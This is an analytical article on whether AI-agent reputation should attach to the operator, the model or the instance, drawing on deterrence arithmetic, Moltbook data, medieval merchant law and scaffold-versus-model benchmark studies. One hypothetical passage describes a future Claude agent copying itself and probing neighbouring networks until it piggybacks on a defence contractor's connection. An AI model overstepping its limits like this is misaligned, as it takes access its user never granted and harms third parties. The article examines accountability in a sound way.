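# Whether reputation should attach to the operator, the model or the agent instance

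## Operators, models, instances and the two jobs of a reputation record

A reputation system collects feedback on how participants in a market or community have behaved, combines it, and gives the result to people deciding whether to deal with them. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000) gave a similar definition in the early years of online auctions, and eBay's seller ratings are still the familiar example.

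An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, software trained on very large amounts of text, to plan and carry out tasks such as booking a trip or negotiating a price. One company can run thousands of copies of the same agent and hire them out to strangers. When a copy does a job badly, whoever keeps the ratings has to decide whether the complaint goes on the record of the company, the model that all the copies share, or the single copy that did the job.

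The question hardly comes up with human traders. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, point out that a person's identity rests on having one body, and a corporation's on stable institutions such as the law. Agents that run on language models have no such basis for identity by default, so the designer of a reputation system has to choose one.

### What an agent consists of

In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that reputation cannot work for these agents. They start by breaking an agent into six parts, a breakdown that is useful even if one rejects their conclusion. They credit it to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues on the dangers that arise when many AI agents interact. The table applies the six parts to an imaginary agent that a travel agency uses to book trips.

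| Part | In the travel agent | Term used here |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model weights | The trained numbers inside, say, Anthropic's Claude | Model |
| Orchestration logic | Code that splits a trip into searches, comparisons and bookings | Configuration |
| External memory | Stored notes on earlier customers and jobs | Configuration |
| Prompt | Standing instructions, such as a rule to confirm prices before paying | Configuration |
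| Action interface | Permission to search flights and charge a card | Configuration |
| Runtime context | The conversation and search results for the job in hand | Instance |

The *model* is the set of trained weights, which many companies and agents may share. The *configuration* is everything around the model that shapes the agent's conduct: prompt, tools, memory and orchestration code. In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) start from the observation that two agents configured differently will perform differently, even though both are built around a language model.

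An *instance* is one running agent with its own identifier and task history, and it lasts longer than a single conversation. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) presents a benchmark for such persistent agents, testing an installed agent whose identity survives when a new conversation begins. Two instances that start with the same configuration can diverge because each stores different memories.

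The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys the agents, pays for them and can start or stop them. In this example, it is the travel agency. The table leaves out the operator because it is not part of the software. Hammond and colleagues use the wider word "principal" for whoever an agent acts on behalf of. That is often the operator, but a customer who hires the agency's agent for an afternoon could also be a principal. The operator is usually separate from the developer; here, Anthropic trains Claude and the agency pays to use it.

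A *unit of record* is the thing whose past conduct a system combines into one score. A *pooled record* is one score for everything an operator's instances do, and a *per-instance record* is a separate score for each instance, based only on that instance's jobs.

These units stop matching one to one as soon as the agency makes ordinary business decisions. Suppose it runs its booking agent on Claude and its refund agent on Google's Gemini. The agency's record now mixes the work of two models. Rival agencies, law firms and hobbyists also run agents on Claude. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of agent products, which found that most rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. A record for Claude would therefore mix the conduct of many unconnected operators.

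Next month the agency finds that OpenAI's GPT is cheaper and moves the booking agent over to it. The agent keeps its name, its customer notes and its reviews. *Identity Is More Than Recall* describes architectures designed for this, which keep an agent's identity and private state separate from a replaceable model. Hu and colleagues use the same swap, from Claude to GPT, to show that an agent's behaviour can change while its outward identity stays the same. They add that the agent's reputation also stays the same under ERC-8004, a draft standard that ties an agent's identity to a wallet address on the Ethereum blockchain. One name can also cover several models at once, if a coordinating program gives parts of each job to different sub-agents.

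Perrier and Bennett find it unclear how much an agent can change before it becomes a different one, so it is hard to say whether the agent is still the same after the swap. For a reputation system, the question that is easier to answer is what the record is for.

### Informing and disciplining

Hu and colleagues call a reputation mechanism "both an informational device and a sanctioning institution". A record informs customers when past conduct helps them predict future conduct. It disciplines someone when the prospect of losing future business over a bad mark changes what they do.

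Economists trace these two jobs to two problems. *Reputation Feedback and Trust in Online Platforms* illustrates the problem of hidden quality with an Airbnb host who knows the flat is defective and conceals it. The other problem is hidden action, or moral hazard, where the outcome depends on effort that the guest cannot observe. Old reviews help guests avoid a defective flat because defects tend to last. Reviews also give a lazy host a reason to make an effort, because the next bad one will reduce bookings.

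The informing job is a matter of estimation. Taylor, Barakat and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation*, review computer models of trust, many of which treat a score as the likelihood that the next interaction will succeed. One common model counts α successful jobs and β unsuccessful ones and takes the expected value of a beta distribution with those parameters:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

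An agent with 99 good jobs and one bad job scores 0.99. So does an agent with 9,900 good jobs and 100 bad ones, though the longer history justifies far more confidence in the score. Attaching reputation to the operator or the model therefore has an advantage, since either accumulates jobs much faster than a single instance does.

The advantage lasts only as long as the jobs resemble each other. Taylor and colleagues explain that old ratings become less relevant when performance drifts, so several systems give recent ratings more weight. A change of model is a sudden drift. The booking agent earned its 99 good ratings using Claude but will use GPT for the next job, so those ratings are less relevant to it.

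A prediction about one agent can draw on the conduct of unrelated agents. Some of the systems that Taylor and colleagues review form "stereotypes". When an agent has little history, these systems estimate its conduct from that of other agents with similar visible traits. Similarly, a traveller who has used other airport taxis can guess that a new one will have room for suitcases. That experience is good evidence about the new taxi, but it would be absurd to punish its driver for what other drivers did.

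Disciplining needs a different sort of connection, between the mark and somebody's income. Hu and colleagues give the example of Uber, which can remove a driver whose rating falls below a threshold. The incentive fits in one line. Let *b* be what an operator saves by skimping on a job, *p* the chance that a complaint about it reaches the record, and *V* the future profit that the complaint drives away. Doing the job properly pays when

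$$b < pV$$

Jurca and Faltings (2007) explain why a shared record is stronger than private memory. An operator loses only one customer if nobody else learns of the cheating, whereas a record visible to the whole market lets honest work bring gains from everyone in it. Sharing therefore raises *V* in the formula. The formula also requires a party that decides to skimp and stands to lose the profit, and neither a model's weights nor a running program obviously qualifies.

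So the best unit for prediction may be a poor unit for deterrence. Suppose that the agency's booking agents draw complaints on 0.2% of jobs and its refund agents on 1.8%, and that both do equal numbers of jobs. A pooled record shows 1%, which is five times the true rate for booking customers and little more than half the true rate for refund customers. Separate records for the two configurations would inform both groups better. But the pooled record is useful as a deterrent, because the agency decides how much to spend on fixing refunds, and neglecting them would also put its booking business at risk.

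A per-instance record can predict very well how an instance with unusual memories or a faulty set-up will behave. Its *V* is what the agency loses when customers avoid that one copy, which may be close to nothing if another copy can take over the work. A record for the model may predict faults that every copy shares, but a bad mark hurts the developer and all the operators that use the model, so a careless operator bears only a small part of the loss.

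Misconduct often has more than one source, which makes it even harder to choose which unit reputation should attach to. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of agents on a social network, describes human operators writing the files that set an agent's views, tone and topics. An operator can use those files to order spam or manipulation, and the agent will carry out the order at scale if the model lacks adequate safeguards. The misconduct then results from both the operator's choice and the model's weak safeguards.

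The two jobs depend on each other, though it may still be right to give each its own record. Customers turn away from a bad record because they think it predicts something. If a pooled score predicts little about the instance they are about to hire, sensible customers will give it less weight, and it will then do less to discipline the operator.

### Moltbook and the number of agents per owner

Cases of one operator running very many agents already exist. In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents. Its users typically set up an agent on their own computer with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and direct it to join. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes a reputation system based on "karma", and an agent's profile can also show the X (formerly Twitter) account of the human who claimed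 it. One page can therefore identify both the instance and the operator, two of the units to which reputation could attach.

At the start of February 2026, Moltbook reported about 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz examined the site's exposed database and found roughly 17,000 humans behind them, an average of 88 agents each (Roytburg, 2026, *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*). Wiz also found no real safeguard against mass registration.

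That average may be misleading, because a Wiz researcher had inflated the total. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* (2026) reports that Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, said on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. Within days, Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported him saying that he had his agent register 1 million. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reports only that he said he could register a million in minutes. It is well supported that one person registered accounts in bulk, but the number is uncertain. The reports also leave open whether Moltbook's total still included all of his accounts, in which case the average for everyone else would be much lower.

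| Agents counted | Number | Average over 17,000 owners |
|---|---|---|
| All registered agents | 1,500,000 | 88 |
| Without 500,000 test accounts | 1,000,000 | 59 |
| Without 1 million test accounts | 500,000 | 29 |
| Agents that posted or commented | 185,000 | 11 |

The last row uses a count from *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which found that only about 12% of registered agents had ever been active. This count is probably the best of the four for thinking about reputation, since an account that never acts has no conduct to score.

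The number of owners is also uncertain. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* describes the link to a human as optional, so some registered agents may have no recorded owner, and 88 is one total divided by another rather than the number of agents any particular owner has. Links are much more common among agents in the research data. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) found an owner's handle on 97% of 181,946 agents. But one person may well have several handles. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 owner accounts on X and found that 31% of them had no followers, which suggests that people had created some of them just for Moltbook.

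The same study looked for fleets by grouping agents whose names differ only in a number or a common ending. Of 22,020 agents in its first observation period, 6,823 (31%) belonged to groups of three or more with a shared base name, and the largest group, "coalition_node", had 167 members. Names are weak evidence, as unrelated owners could easily have produced the 125 agents called some variant of "Gpt". Still, fleets of a hundred or more look plausible, and Nagli's test shows that hardly anything stopped a determined owner from creating one several thousand times larger. Duplication is cheap because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, a developer that has paid to train a model can spread the cost over millions of instances.

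### One operator with a thousand instances

Moltbook is a place to talk, and its karma does not measure paid work. A simple market with round numbers helps to compare the three units.

Suppose one operator runs 1,000 instances of a model that other operators also use. Each instance has its own identifier and does 100 jobs a month for strangers. Even when everyone behaves properly, customers complain about 1% of jobs because of honest mistakes, misunderstandings and bad luck. The operator's fleet therefore does 100,000 jobs a month and draws about 1,000 complaints, an average of one per instance.

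Chance alone spreads those complaints unevenly. If every job carries the same independent 1% risk, the probability that an instance receives no complaints in its 100 jobs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In an ordinary month, roughly 366 instances will have no complaints, 370 will have one, 185 will have two, and 79 will have three or more. Those 79 have done nothing different from the rest, but a customer comparing individual scores would see a complaint rate of at least 3% for each of them.

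The operator sees all 1,000 records and controls every instance. It can close an instance with a bad record and open another under a new name (an identity reset). It can also divide deliberate misconduct among the instances so thinly that each one still looks ordinary (blame spreading).

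## The case for the operator

A bad record can discipline only a party that will still exist when customers read it and has something to lose. A model's weights lose nothing when customers go elsewhere, and an instance with a bad record may be gone by tomorrow. The operator of the thousand instances in the last example will still be in business, with money, customers and future bookings to lose.

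The operator also makes the decisions that a penalty should influence. It chooses how many instances to run, which model to use, what to write in their prompt about refunds and how much to spend on checking their work. An instance may skimp on a job without anyone telling it to, but the operator can rewrite the prompt, take away a tool or shut the instance down. If sanctions work only on a party that persists and can lose something, and the operator is such a party and also sets up the instances, then a record meant to deter misconduct should attach to the operator.

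Even critics of agent reputation accept part of this argument. Hu and colleagues argue that companies can have reputations despite having no bodies because people stand behind them: shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. This reasoning applies equally to a company whose agents do the work.

The argument requires that someone can find the operator. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use the term "thin" identity for tying every action an AI takes to some human principal. They compare it to the Know Your Customer rules that require banks to link transactions to identifiable people. They are writing about legal liability, but a pooled record depends on the same link.

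They illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user accepts Claude's offer to speed up their home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service built on GPT-7, while a group of small Qwen agents probes nearby access points. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, so a bad rating would come too late to affect them, and nobody claims the Claude agent that approved the connection.

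Arbel and colleagues point out that even a well-meaning user risks liability by deploying agents, so users would, other things being equal, prefer their agents' actions to be hard to trace. Starting another instance is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or forming a company.

### The deterrence arithmetic

The earlier condition for honest work, *b* < *pV*, covered one job and one record. To compare pooled and per-instance records, let *g* be what the operator gains from one cheat, *p* the chance that the cheat is recorded, *v* the value of one instance's good record, *c* the cost of replacing an instance and *N* the number of instances. Assume for now that one recorded cheat destroys a record completely, and that a replacement earns as much as the instance it replaces.

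With separate records, an operator whose instance has a ruined record can keep it and lose *v*, or replace it and pay *c*. It will take the cheaper option, so cheating pays when

$$g > p \times \min(v, c)$$

Suppose that *N* is 1,000, *v* is $200, *p* is 0.1 and *c* is $5. The operator will replace any instance whose record is ruined. Each cheat carries a one-in-ten chance of spending $5 on a replacement, or 50 cents on average, so any cheat worth more than that is profitable. The $200 value of the record doesn't affect the decision. A newcomer penalty would raise *c*, but this market has none.

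A pooled record is worth *N* × *v*, or $200,000, and closing one instance does nothing to repair it. A single cheat now pays only when

$$g > p \times N \times v$$

which comes to $20,000. That is 40,000 times the threshold under separate records, and on its face it settles the matter in favour of the operator.

But an operator that is prepared to cheat with one instance can cheat with many, and it can lose the pooled record only once. If *m* instances cheat once each, cheating pays when

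$$m \times g > \left[1 - (1-p)^m\right] \times N \times v$$

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the cheats reaches the record. When all 1,000 instances cheat, this term is almost exactly 1 and *m* equals *N*, so the condition simplifies to *g* > *v* and the threshold falls from $20,000 to about $200.

Suppose a cheat brings in $500. Doing it once has an expected cost of $20,000, so the operator refrains. If the operator cheats with every instance, it brings in $500,000 and loses a record worth $200,000. The scheme becomes profitable once a little over 400 instances take part.

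| Records and plan | Cheating pays above (*p* = 0.1) | Cheating pays above (*p* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records, $5 replacement | $0.50 | $5 |
| Separate records, no replacement | $20 | $200 |
| Pooled record, one instance cheats | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Pooled record, 100 instances cheat | about $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Pooled record, all 1,000 cheat | about $200 | $200 |

If every cheat reaches the record and the operator cannot replace instances, separate records already deter any cheat worth less than $200. Pooling the records adds nothing against an operator that cheats through every instance, because it multiplies both the gain and the loss by a thousand. Pooling does help when each cheat has only a one-in-ten chance of being recorded, because a thousand cheats are almost sure to leave at least one mark on the pooled record. This raises the threshold from $20 to $200. Pooling also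 helps when instances are cheap to replace, even with perfect detection.

Economists reached a similar result when they studied collusion. Firms that compete in several markets may find it easier to keep prices high, because a firm that undercuts its rivals in one market risks retaliation in all of them. *Firm Reputation and Horizontal Integration* (Cai and Obara, 2009) summarises the classic analysis by Bernheim and Whinston (1990). If firms can observe each other perfectly, meeting in several markets can help them collude when their competitive positions are uneven across those markets, but not when the markets are symmetric.

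The thousand identical instances are a symmetric case. Real operators often have uneven businesses, and pooling their records then deters more cheating. Suppose the travel agency's booking record is worth $400, its refund record is worth $50, and a cheat in either business gains $100. Assume also perfect detection and no replacement. With separate records, the agency cheats on refunds because it gains $100 and loses only $50. With a pooled record, any cheating loses the full $450, while the agency gains only $100 by cheating in one business or $200 by cheating in both, so it cheats in neither.

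### Honest mistakes and the harsh rule

No market could run for long if one recorded cheat destroyed the standing of a thousand instances. The operator in the example does 100,000 jobs a month. If customers wrongly report one honest job in 100,000 as a cheat, an honest operator has only a 37% chance of getting through a month without a false report. Even at one in a million, about 70% of honest operators would lose their standing within a year. An operator that expects to lose its standing whatever it does has little reason to protect it, so *v* would fall, and the deterrent would fall with it.

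A workable rule has to tolerate some complaints. Honest work by this fleet draws about 1,000 complaints a month, with a standard deviation of about 31 if the complaints are independent. If customers leave the operator only when a month's total goes above 1,100, an honest operator will lose them in less than one month in a thousand.

That tolerance makes the deterrent against small cheats much weaker. If customers cannot tell a cheat from an honest mistake, one cheat adds a tenth of a complaint on average to a total of about 1,000. That raises the chance of crossing the line by roughly nine in a million, so the expected loss on a $200,000 record is a little under $2. If every instance cheats once, the expected total rises to 1,100 and the operator loses its record about half the time, an expected loss of about $100 per cheat. The operator's most tempting plan is therefore to cheat only occasionally,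 whereas under the harsh rule it was to cheat everywhere.

Cai and Obara find the same weakness in a more general model. Their firm serves several separate markets and chooses high or low effort in each. Customers cannot see the effort, only a noisy signal of quality. In the firm's best arrangement, customers in every market keep buying while the average signal stays above a cut-off, and all of them leave if it falls below. A firm formed by merging several others has more to lose from any one cheat, and customers have a clearer average to judge it by. But it can also cheat in just one market, where the effect on the average is small. Under mild conditions, a cut-off strict enough to prevent this smallest cheat also prevents all the larger ones.

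Their formula also shows how far averaging can help. With *n* markets, the variance of the noise in the average signal is

$$\sigma_\eta^2 + \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{n}$$

where the first term comes from production shocks that hit the whole firm at once and the second from differences in taste between markets. Adding markets shrinks only the second term. The figure of 31 complaints above relied on mistakes being independent, which is optimistic for a fleet that shares one model and one prompt. A faulty update could spoil jobs across all 1,000 instances in the same week, and an honest operator would look like one that had decided to cheat everywhere.

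In this model, even a firm that never shirks eventually loses its reputation, because some period will be unlucky enough. But the penalty can be temporary. In one version, the firm keeps its customers by cutting its price steeply until a good signal restores its reputation, much as an airline offers discounts after a crash. An operator could do the same after a bad month.

The model favours smaller firms when trades are frequent and news spreads fast, when the gain from cheating is small relative to honest profit, and when customers have precise information. Markets for agents may well have very frequent trades and instant ratings, which counts against putting a huge fleet under one score. But the firms in the model cannot close a branch and open an identical one for $5. Where agents can be replaced that cheaply, the ease of replacement probably matters more than the speed of trade.

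Cai and Obara add that the merged firm behaves better because it decides for all its branches together and its customers know this, and that size alone does not strengthen a firm's incentives. Their finding favours pooling reputation by operator rather than by model, because an operator decides for its whole fleet, while the businesses that run agents on Claude are unconnected and have no common decision-maker.

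### Towns that answered for their merchants' debts

Merchants in medieval Europe relied on a version of the pooled record for centuries. Those from distant towns lent to each other and bought goods for later delivery, although no impartial court had power over both sides. In *History Lessons*, the economic historian Avner Greif (2006) calls the arrangement that made this possible the community responsibility system and presents it as the origin of trade between strangers in Europe.

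Greif's *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis* describes how medieval courts held a merchant's home town responsible for his debts. If a merchant defaulted on a debt abroad, the lender complained to the local court, which asked the court of the merchant's home town for compensation. If the home town refused, the local court seized the goods of anyone from that town it could find. In 1238, for example, a woman named Beatrice told the Florentine court that the heirs of Ubaldo Viscount owed her money. Pisa declined to pay, and Florence granted her request for retaliation against the Pisans.

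The practice was widespread. By 1256, towns with 65% of England's urban population had charters that allowed and regulated such seizures. Of 44 surviving Florentine commercial treaties from the early twelfth century to 1300, 33 mention the system.

Greif's model explains why it worked. A merchant close to retirement has no future trade to protect and gains by defaulting on a last loan. Lenders foresee this and refuse that loan. The loan before it then becomes the last, so they refuse that one too, and so on back to the start of the merchant's career. A town avoids this problem because it always has younger merchants who want to go on borrowing abroad. Its court therefore prefers to compensate the lender and recover the money from the defaulter, with a fine that covers the loan, the interest and the costs of both courts. Some English boroughs claimed double from the debtor, and others expelled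 debtors who would not pay.

An instance that its operator is about to shut down is like the merchant about to retire, and the operator is like the town. The comparison is weaker for passing on the penalty. The town could take money from the merchant who had caused the trouble, but an instance usually owns nothing, so the operator bears the loss and can only repair or close the instance.

Operators can also cheat on a large scale much more easily than medieval merchants, who would have had to organise a conspiracy to default together. An operator may need only to change one prompt. Greif's main condition compares the value of a town's future trade with the cost of making good a single default. In a footnote, Greif considers the case where all the town's borrowers can default together, which corresponds to all-out cheating in the arithmetic above. The future trade then has to be worth more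 than all their debts combined.

The towns also had false alarms, because two courts could honestly disagree, on the same evidence, about whether a merchant had defaulted. When they did, trade between the towns stopped for a limited time. For Florence alone, Greif counts 36 disputes, seizures or stoppages between 1280 and 1298. The stoppages hurt merchants who had done nothing wrong, but without them a town could have gained by denying real defaults or claiming false ones.

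By the late thirteenth century, towns in England and Italy were trying to abolish the system. Trade had grown, which made stoppages more frequent and expensive. The towns had grown too, so fewer of their members knew each other. People who lived just outside English towns posed as townsmen, cheated foreign merchants and went home, beyond the reach of the town's court. At the fair of St Ives, cases turned into long arguments about whether a debtor belonged to the town. Greif (2002) concludes that the system contributed to its own decline by encouraging the trade that made it less efficient.

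Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, emphasize the courts more. In their model, communities and courts suit different kinds of transaction, but courts weaken enforcement by communities. On either account, a pooled record is only as reliable as the checks on who belongs to the pool. People once checked membership by dialect, shared lodgings and personal acquaintance. An agent can claim to act for any operator unless operators have some way to vouch for their agents.

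In *Essays in Economic Theory* (2008), Deb modelled how much could be achieved without such checks, and later published the model as *Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (2020). Members of two communities repeatedly meet in random pairs. Each player sees only their own dealings and hears a name that nobody can verify. A victim who detects a deviation but cannot tell who was behind it punishes everyone they later meet from the other community. Deb proves that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could guarantee for themselves.

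The threat is hard to make believable, because punishing innocent partners might hurt the victim as well. Deb's solution divides play into blocks, with strategies that leave each player equally well off whether they start a block by treating a partner generously or harshly, so the victim loses nothing by being harsh. To expose impostors, players use a "signature" at the second meeting in each block, an action that depends on what the pair did at their first meeting, which only the two of them saw.

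The proof shows only that such an equilibrium exists, and real markets may never reach it. It also assumes that players expect to keep trading indefinitely. That is true of an operator that collects the future earnings of every instance, but not of a disposable instance.

### When nobody stands behind the agent

Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator responsible works for today's API services, where a known business pays for access to a model and can suffer the consequences. They think it will work less and less well, a process they call "principal erosion". As agents delegate to other agents, the person nominally in charge takes the blame for conduct they barely understand or control. Eventually an agent may have nobody in charge of it, for example because another agent created it, because someone abandoned it but left it running, or because a DAO (an organisation that runs through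 code on a blockchain) deployed it. Some agents already control their own cryptocurrency wallets.

Long chains of delegation weaken the argument less than this suggests. An operator that cannot supervise every sub-agent still decides whether to deploy the agent that creates them, and on what terms. If its reputation depends on whatever happens further down the chain, it has a reason to delegate less or choose its suppliers more carefully. This can be unfair to an operator that took every reasonable precaution, but the incentive remains. Agents with no owner are a more serious problem, because nobody then suffers for a bad record.

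Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", or algorithmic corporation, a registered company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose who owns it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record.

The A-corp would identify itself with a cryptographic key. Whichever AI manages the company would hold the key and issue tokens that give other agents limited permissions. One instance might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the token before acting on a request, which gives it the kind of proof of membership that the growing medieval towns lacked. Investigators could later trace the token through the chain of delegation to the company and its owners. The law would treat anything done with the company's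 credentials as the company's own act, so it could not escape responsibility by arguing that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority.

Hu and colleagues reply that the A-corp rearranges liability without making the agent itself accountable. That is true, but the case for the operator requires only an owner with something to lose, and the A-corp would supply one for every agent that used it. An agent with its own wallet could still trade outside the system with anyone willing to deal with it. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, so they favour legal mandates at chokepoints such as access to US markets and computing power.

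They doubt that human owners can prevent every harm, so they also want "thick" identity, a way to tell agents apart so that the law can act on them directly. For the same reason, they would give owners limited liability. An owner could normally lose no more than their stake, but courts could go further if the company had too little capital or served as cover for fraud.

Limited liability brings back the problem of cheap replacement, this time for whole companies. The pooled thresholds assumed that the operator could not start again under a new name. If setting up a new company and moving the whole fleet into it costs *C*, the operator can lose at most the smaller of *Nv* and *C*. With *C* at $1,000, a single cheat is profitable if it gains more than $100, instead of $20,000, and cheating with every instance is profitable if each cheat gains more than about $1.

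Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage owners from multiplying A-corps, and they note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. The fees would have to be steep to protect a record worth $200,000. Disclosure of ownership looks like the cheaper safeguard, since customers who know who owns a new A-corp can hold the record of the owner's old A-corp against it.

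Legislators may not include that safeguard. On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, which Arbel and colleagues discuss in a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*. The bill would make a company liable, with its assets, for harm its agents cause, and require it to carry the word "Automatizada" in its name. But it doesn't provide for a registry, keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim might never find out which company's agent caused the harm.

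## The case for the model, and how far shared weights settle conduct

A customer who cannot find out which company operates an agent may still be able to find out which model it runs on. If the model is Claude, the customer can ask how the many other agents that run on Claude have behaved.

The case for the model is that every copy has the same weights, so it should have much the same habits. Each copy will misread the same sort of refund rule and give way to the same sort of pressure, so a failure by one is evidence about all of them. Customers therefore know a good deal about a new instance before it has done any work, because its model has already done millions of jobs.

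### What a model's record is good for

A shared record can expose rare faults. Suppose a model mishandles one booking in 100,000 by charging a card twice when an airline's site times out. An instance that does 100 jobs a month would make this mistake about once in 83 years. An operator with a thousand instances would see it about once a month and could easily blame it on bad luck. A record shared by 500 operators of that size would show about 500 cases a month, enough for somebody to spot the pattern and tell the developer.

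The other use is for newcomers. *The wrapper problem*, a forum post on agent reputation, complains that an agent built entirely from well-tested parts still starts at zero under designs such as ERC-8004. The model's record could give it a starting estimate. In the beta formula for scores, this means crediting the instance with some imaginary jobs, α₀ good and β₀ bad, before it does any real ones. The right number depends on how widely agents that share the model differ. If their true success rates follow a beta distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, it is

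$$\alpha_0 + \beta_0 = \frac{m(1-m)}{s^2} - 1$$

Suppose that agents on a model succeed 98% of the time on average. If *s*, the spread in success rates among agents with the same weights, is 2 percentage points, the model's record counts as much as 48 of a new instance's own jobs, and an instance with one complaint in its first ten jobs scores 97%. If *s* is 5 points, the model's record counts as much as only about 7 jobs, and the same instance scores 93%. Its own ten jobs alone would give 90%. The case for the model is therefore stronger when agents with the same weights differ less, and researchers can measure how much they differ.

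Records of this kind already exist in a rough form. Benchmarks score models on standard tasks, developers publish system cards that report safety tests on each new model, and public lists of AI incidents often name the model involved. The benchmarks and system cards describe tests rather than work for customers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) also points out that most published safety evaluations test the model by itself, whereas businesses usually wrap it in other software.

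Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that testing a model alone cannot establish how a deployed system will behave. They describe two medical advice systems with identical weights. When a doctor asks about a drug interaction, one system passes the question straight to the model, which answers immediately. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before answering. Testing the model alone could not distinguish the two systems. The argument is sound, but it does not show how large such differences usually are.

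### How much the model explains

Researchers call most of an agent's configuration a scaffold or harness. Public leaderboards for coding agents are good for comparing the scaffold's influence with the model's, because different teams sometimes run the same model in different scaffolds.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, treats the ability of each agent *a* as a sum of three parts:

$$\theta_a = \mu_{\text{model}} + \gamma_{\text{scaffold}} + \delta_{\text{pair}}$$

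The last term covers any effect specific to a particular combination of model and scaffold. The chance of solving a task then depends on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty.

Bulut first fitted this to 166 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular combination of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so for most entries the model's effect could not be separated from the scaffold's. Among the 35 entries where models and scaffolds overlapped properly, the model's share rose to 81%, though with so few entries it could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 93%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks and much better overlap, the model's share was 88%.

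These results support using the model's record as a starting estimate. For Terminal-Bench agents whose model and scaffold had both appeared in other entries, Bulut predicted the success rate with an average error of 4.1 points. The average of other entries with the same model was nearly as accurate, with an error of 4.9 points, while the average of all agents was off by 18.4.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Of the variance explained by the model, the scaffold and their interaction, the model accounted for 80%, almost exactly what Bulut found. But these factors explained little of the total variance in success or failure on a single task. The model explained 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%, while the choice of task explained 32% and 65% could not be attributed to any of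 these factors. The model therefore explains most of the difference between coding agents' average results, but very little of whether an agent's next job will go well.

Gringras's experiment measures something closer to what customers mean by conduct. It ran six models through four safety tests, which covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The models answered directly and in three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. By the same calculation, the model's share is about 60%.

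| Tasks | Model | Scaffold | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping entries (Bulut) | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all entries (Bulut) | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (Dan and colleagues) | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Four safety tests (Gringras) | about 60% | about 20% | about 20% |

The last two rows leave out variation due to tasks and chance. The safety row also leaves out variation from models and scaffolds doing well on some tests and badly on others, which was larger than the effect of the scaffold itself.

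Two of Gringras's scaffolds lowered the overall rate of safe answers by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, gives them to separate workers and merges their answers. On the sycophancy test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with map-reduce, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. Some of the overall drop may come from the test itself, since the workers usually did not see the multiple-choice options. Even so, an operator using map-reduce could learn little from either model's average. Vishwarupe and colleagues saw a similar split in 180 transcripts from three models. A prompt that told the model to help users check its answers raised one model to the top of the scale and had no effect on another.

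In other comparisons, the scaffold matters much more. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, changing the scaffold raised a fixed model's score by 11.0 points, while changing the model in a fixed scaffold made a difference of only 5 to 6 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a coding scaffold and 34% in a general-purpose one. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 27-point gap between two scaffolds for GPT-4o on customer-service tasks, but each scaffold was tested on 15 tasks, so the gap amounts to four tasks.

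These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the model's share depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers compare. Bulut's SWE-bench entries span three years, and the worst solved almost nothing while the best solved 79%, so differences between models are bound to look large. *DeltaScience* swapped a model for a smaller sibling or for a rival of similar strength. A customer choosing among this year's leading models makes a similar comparison, so the scaffold will matter more to that customer than the 80% figures suggest.

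Models also differ in how much the scaffold affects their scores. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored within two points of their best in every scaffold, while Inkling ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. By the formula for newcomers, even Inkling's record would count as about 65 jobs for an agent in an unfamiliar scaffold. That estimate is probably too high, because three standard scaffolds vary much less than the prompts, tools and memories that thousands of operators would supply.

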